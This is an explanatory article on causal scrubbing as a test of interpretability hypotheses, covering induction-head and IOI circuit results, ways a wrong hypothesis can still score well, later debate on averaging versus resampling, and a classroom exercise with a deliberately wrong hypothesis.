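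Some of the people who wrote the 2022 induction heads paper guessed the textbook circuit's score beforehand, and most of their guesses were about right. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, later said the experiments showed that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. That is fair for these two heads on web text. But the 35% is the score for the claim that nothing outside the textbook circuit matters, so it doesn't measure how much of the mechanism the textbook gets right.

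### The test on indirect object identification

A member of Wang's team later ran a similar test on the IOI circuit at Redwood and posted the results in a comment. The first version connected the circuit's heads as in the published diagram, with separate links for queries, keys and values, and let information between heads pass through any MLP. The second version allowed only direct links between heads inside the circuit, and took the name movers' keys and values from MLP 0 at the IO and S1 positions. Some paths from the embeddings into the circuit stayed open.

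| Test | Logit difference, mean ± standard deviation | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs left free | 1.854 ± 2.127 | 50% ± 57 |
| Direct links only | 0.831 ± 2.127 | 22% ± 64 |

(One of the spreads is probably a copying error, since 64% of the original logit difference would be about 2.4.)

The spreads matter as much as the averages. If the logit differences were normally distributed, the scrubbed model would give the wrong name the higher logit in about 19% of cases in the first test and more than a third in the second. The ordinary model does this in 0.7% of cases.

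### Why 50% and not 87%

The test that gave the 87% faithfulness score also left the MLPs free, so the MLPs can't explain the gap between 87% and 50%. Two other differences probably explain it.

One is the replacement value. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent activations from the same distribution with average $\mu$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2,$$

so a resampled activation is typically further from the original than the average is. In a purely linear model this would add noise without changing the mean score. But the softmaxes, MLPs and layer norms aren't linear, and Liu and Chen cite evidence that patching causes larger interaction effects as the replacement gets further from the original. Zhang and colleagues' much lower score for the 26 heads with resampling than with averages points the same way.

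The other difference is that the 87% test keeps all the connections among the circuit's heads, while the scrubbing test keeps only those in the diagram. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured how much this can matter for a core of edges shared by several circuits. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved gave accuracies of 0.51 to 0.99 across models, while keeping only the selected edges gave 0.12 to 0.62.

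The two IOI tests don't separate these causes. A student could separate them by resampling everything outside the 26 heads while keeping all the connections among them, then removing the connections that aren't in the diagram.

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

The vaguest hypothesis treats the whole model as one node that "gets the right answer", and it scores 100%. Vagueness is harder to notice in more realistic cases. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) built a graph that compares $1/x_0$ with $1/x_1$ and tested the hypothesis that it checks whether $x_0 > x_1$. The two comparisons always agree for positive numbers, so the hypothesis passed even though the graph takes reciprocals first. One reply pointed out that breaking the hypothesis into steps helps. For example, a step-by-step account of one sorting algorithm would fail on a model that uses another.

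Errors can also cancel. In another of their examples, a program adds up four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2. Its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Last number | Share of cases | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

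The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. Comparing the error on each example before and after scrubbing reveals the problem, because the average absolute change is 1. Leaving out a component that lowers the score can similarly make the rest of a circuit look better than it is. Chan and colleagues give the negative name movers as an example.

The model produced each resampled activation on a real input, but the combinations may be unnatural. In a second experiment, on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, testing the final hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs. A drop in score could come from the unnatural combination or from a mechanism missing from the hypothesis. Mixing can also raise a false hypothesis's score by breaking up correlations that were hurting the model's performance.

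The dataset also limits what causal scrubbing can test. If two features always occur together, no swap can distinguish them. If only one text has a given combination of features, there is nothing to swap it with. The method also requires feature values to match exactly, so it can't test a claim that two nearly equal values of a continuous feature are interchangeable.

Finally, the score depends on the loss and on the 0% mark. If the induction experiment had set 0% by shuffling the answers, and this had given a loss of 10, the textbook circuit's loss of about 0.194 would count as 99.7% recovered instead of 35%. The parentheses experiment did set 0% this way, and its final hypothesis recovered 72% with a loss of 1.22. That is higher than the 0.573 a model would get by ignoring its input and always giving the two answers their true frequencies. Reporting the raw losses next to the percentage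 lets readers see when a high score comes with a poor loss.

### Replies and later work

Some of the Redwood researchers proposed letting an adversary choose the worst set of swaps that a hypothesis permits. This would catch the cancelling errors above, but the worst case is a poorer measure of how wrong a hypothesis is overall. They were more divided about scoring each example separately, because that would also penalise an explanation for failing to capture random noise in the model.

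A middling score is also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, Shlegeris, one of the researchers, wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew what these scores meant. They would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but couldn't say whether one that scored 50% was mostly right or nearly useless. Shlegeris still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, but concluded that faithful explanations of realistic models are out of reach, and recommended judging interpretability methods by how much they help with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that the method had worked well on very small models, where, for example, an explanation of modular addition held up.

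In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give the strongest recent defence of averaging. They trained models with most weights set to zero so that their circuits would be small enough to read. They admit that these circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that tests that resampled the irrelevant parts were much harder to pass than tests that averaged them. They argue that an unnatural average should hurt a circuit far more often than it helps, so averaging is unlikely to make a bad circuit look good. They also delete each circuit from the full model to check that performance collapses.

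The second check is useful, but results on IOI are a reason to doubt the argument. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the Edge Pruning circuit scored well above the full model with averaging, but about the same with resampling. Those averages came from a different kind of dataset than OpenAI's, so the same may not happen in sparse models.

Other researchers use interchange interventions, in which a swap should change the answer in a predicted way. These are part of the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out in *Causal Abstraction*. Barez and colleagues list them and causal scrubbing as the two popular ways to check a circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) applies one to IOI by swapping the information that Wang and colleagues' algorithm assigns to the S-inhibition heads. In the unmodified model, the answer flipped as predicted in 64.5% of pairs, compared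 with none for a sham hypothesis. This supports the heads' published role more directly than a score for the whole circuit does, but it does not test the rest of the circuit.

Resampling has stayed in use longer than the full causal scrubbing algorithm. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to averaging.

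### An exercise with a wrong hypothesis

A class can run a small version of the test on one of TransformerLens' two-layer attention-only models. Students fill 100 positions with a repeated block of random tokens, vary the block length from 20 to 50 tokens between sequences, and measure the loss from the second copy onwards. They pair each sequence with one that has a different block length. They set the 0% mark at the loss they get when they replace the induction heads' outputs with those from the paired sequence.

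The deliberately wrong hypothesis is that an induction head's key depends only on the token at the attended position. In this first round, queries and values keep their real inputs:

| Hypothesis for the key | From the real sequence | From the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Embedding | All first-layer heads' outputs |
| Repaired | Previous token head's output | Embedding and all other first-layer heads' outputs |

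The parts have to be added together before layer norm. Before running anything, students write down a predicted score and a reason. The wrong hypothesis may get a small positive score even if attention is unfocused, because the head still copies tokens from the real sequence and the right answer is always among them. Zero is the obvious guess, since B no longer contains the information that A came before it, but a student who predicts a small positive score has understood more.

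After the repair, students scrub the query and value as well, using the textbook hypothesis for each, and predict the combined score. A simple method is to add up the separate losses,

$$R_{\text{all}} \approx 100 - (100-R_Q) - (100-R_K) - (100-R_V).$$

For Redwood's textbook circuit, this calculation gives 20%, but the measured figure is 35%, so the three kinds of damage overlap. For all five refinements, it comes within three points of the measured figure. Students then choose one refinement from Redwood's list, predict how much it will add, and test it.

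Two checks have known answers: the score must be 100% if each sequence is its own partner, and 0% if the induction heads keep nothing from the real sequence. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), which studies an induction-style task in GPT-2 small, adds requirements that suit this exercise: a continuous score that still has room to fall, control heads from the same layer, and fresh data for the final test.

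A second round shows how a wrong hypothesis can pass. Students give every sequence the same block length. To test the claim that the tokens don't affect where an induction head attends, they replace the head's whole attention pattern with the one from the partner sequence. The score should be close to 100%, because the head attends the same distance back in every sequence. The score should drop sharply when block lengths vary.

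Redwood taught causal scrubbing at REMIX, its January 2023 research sprint. An early draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, invited readers to apply if they wanted to try the method in person. Scheurer and colleagues later worked from the programme's training materials. It is unclear whether REMIX or any other course has asked students to scrub a deliberately wrong hypothesis.
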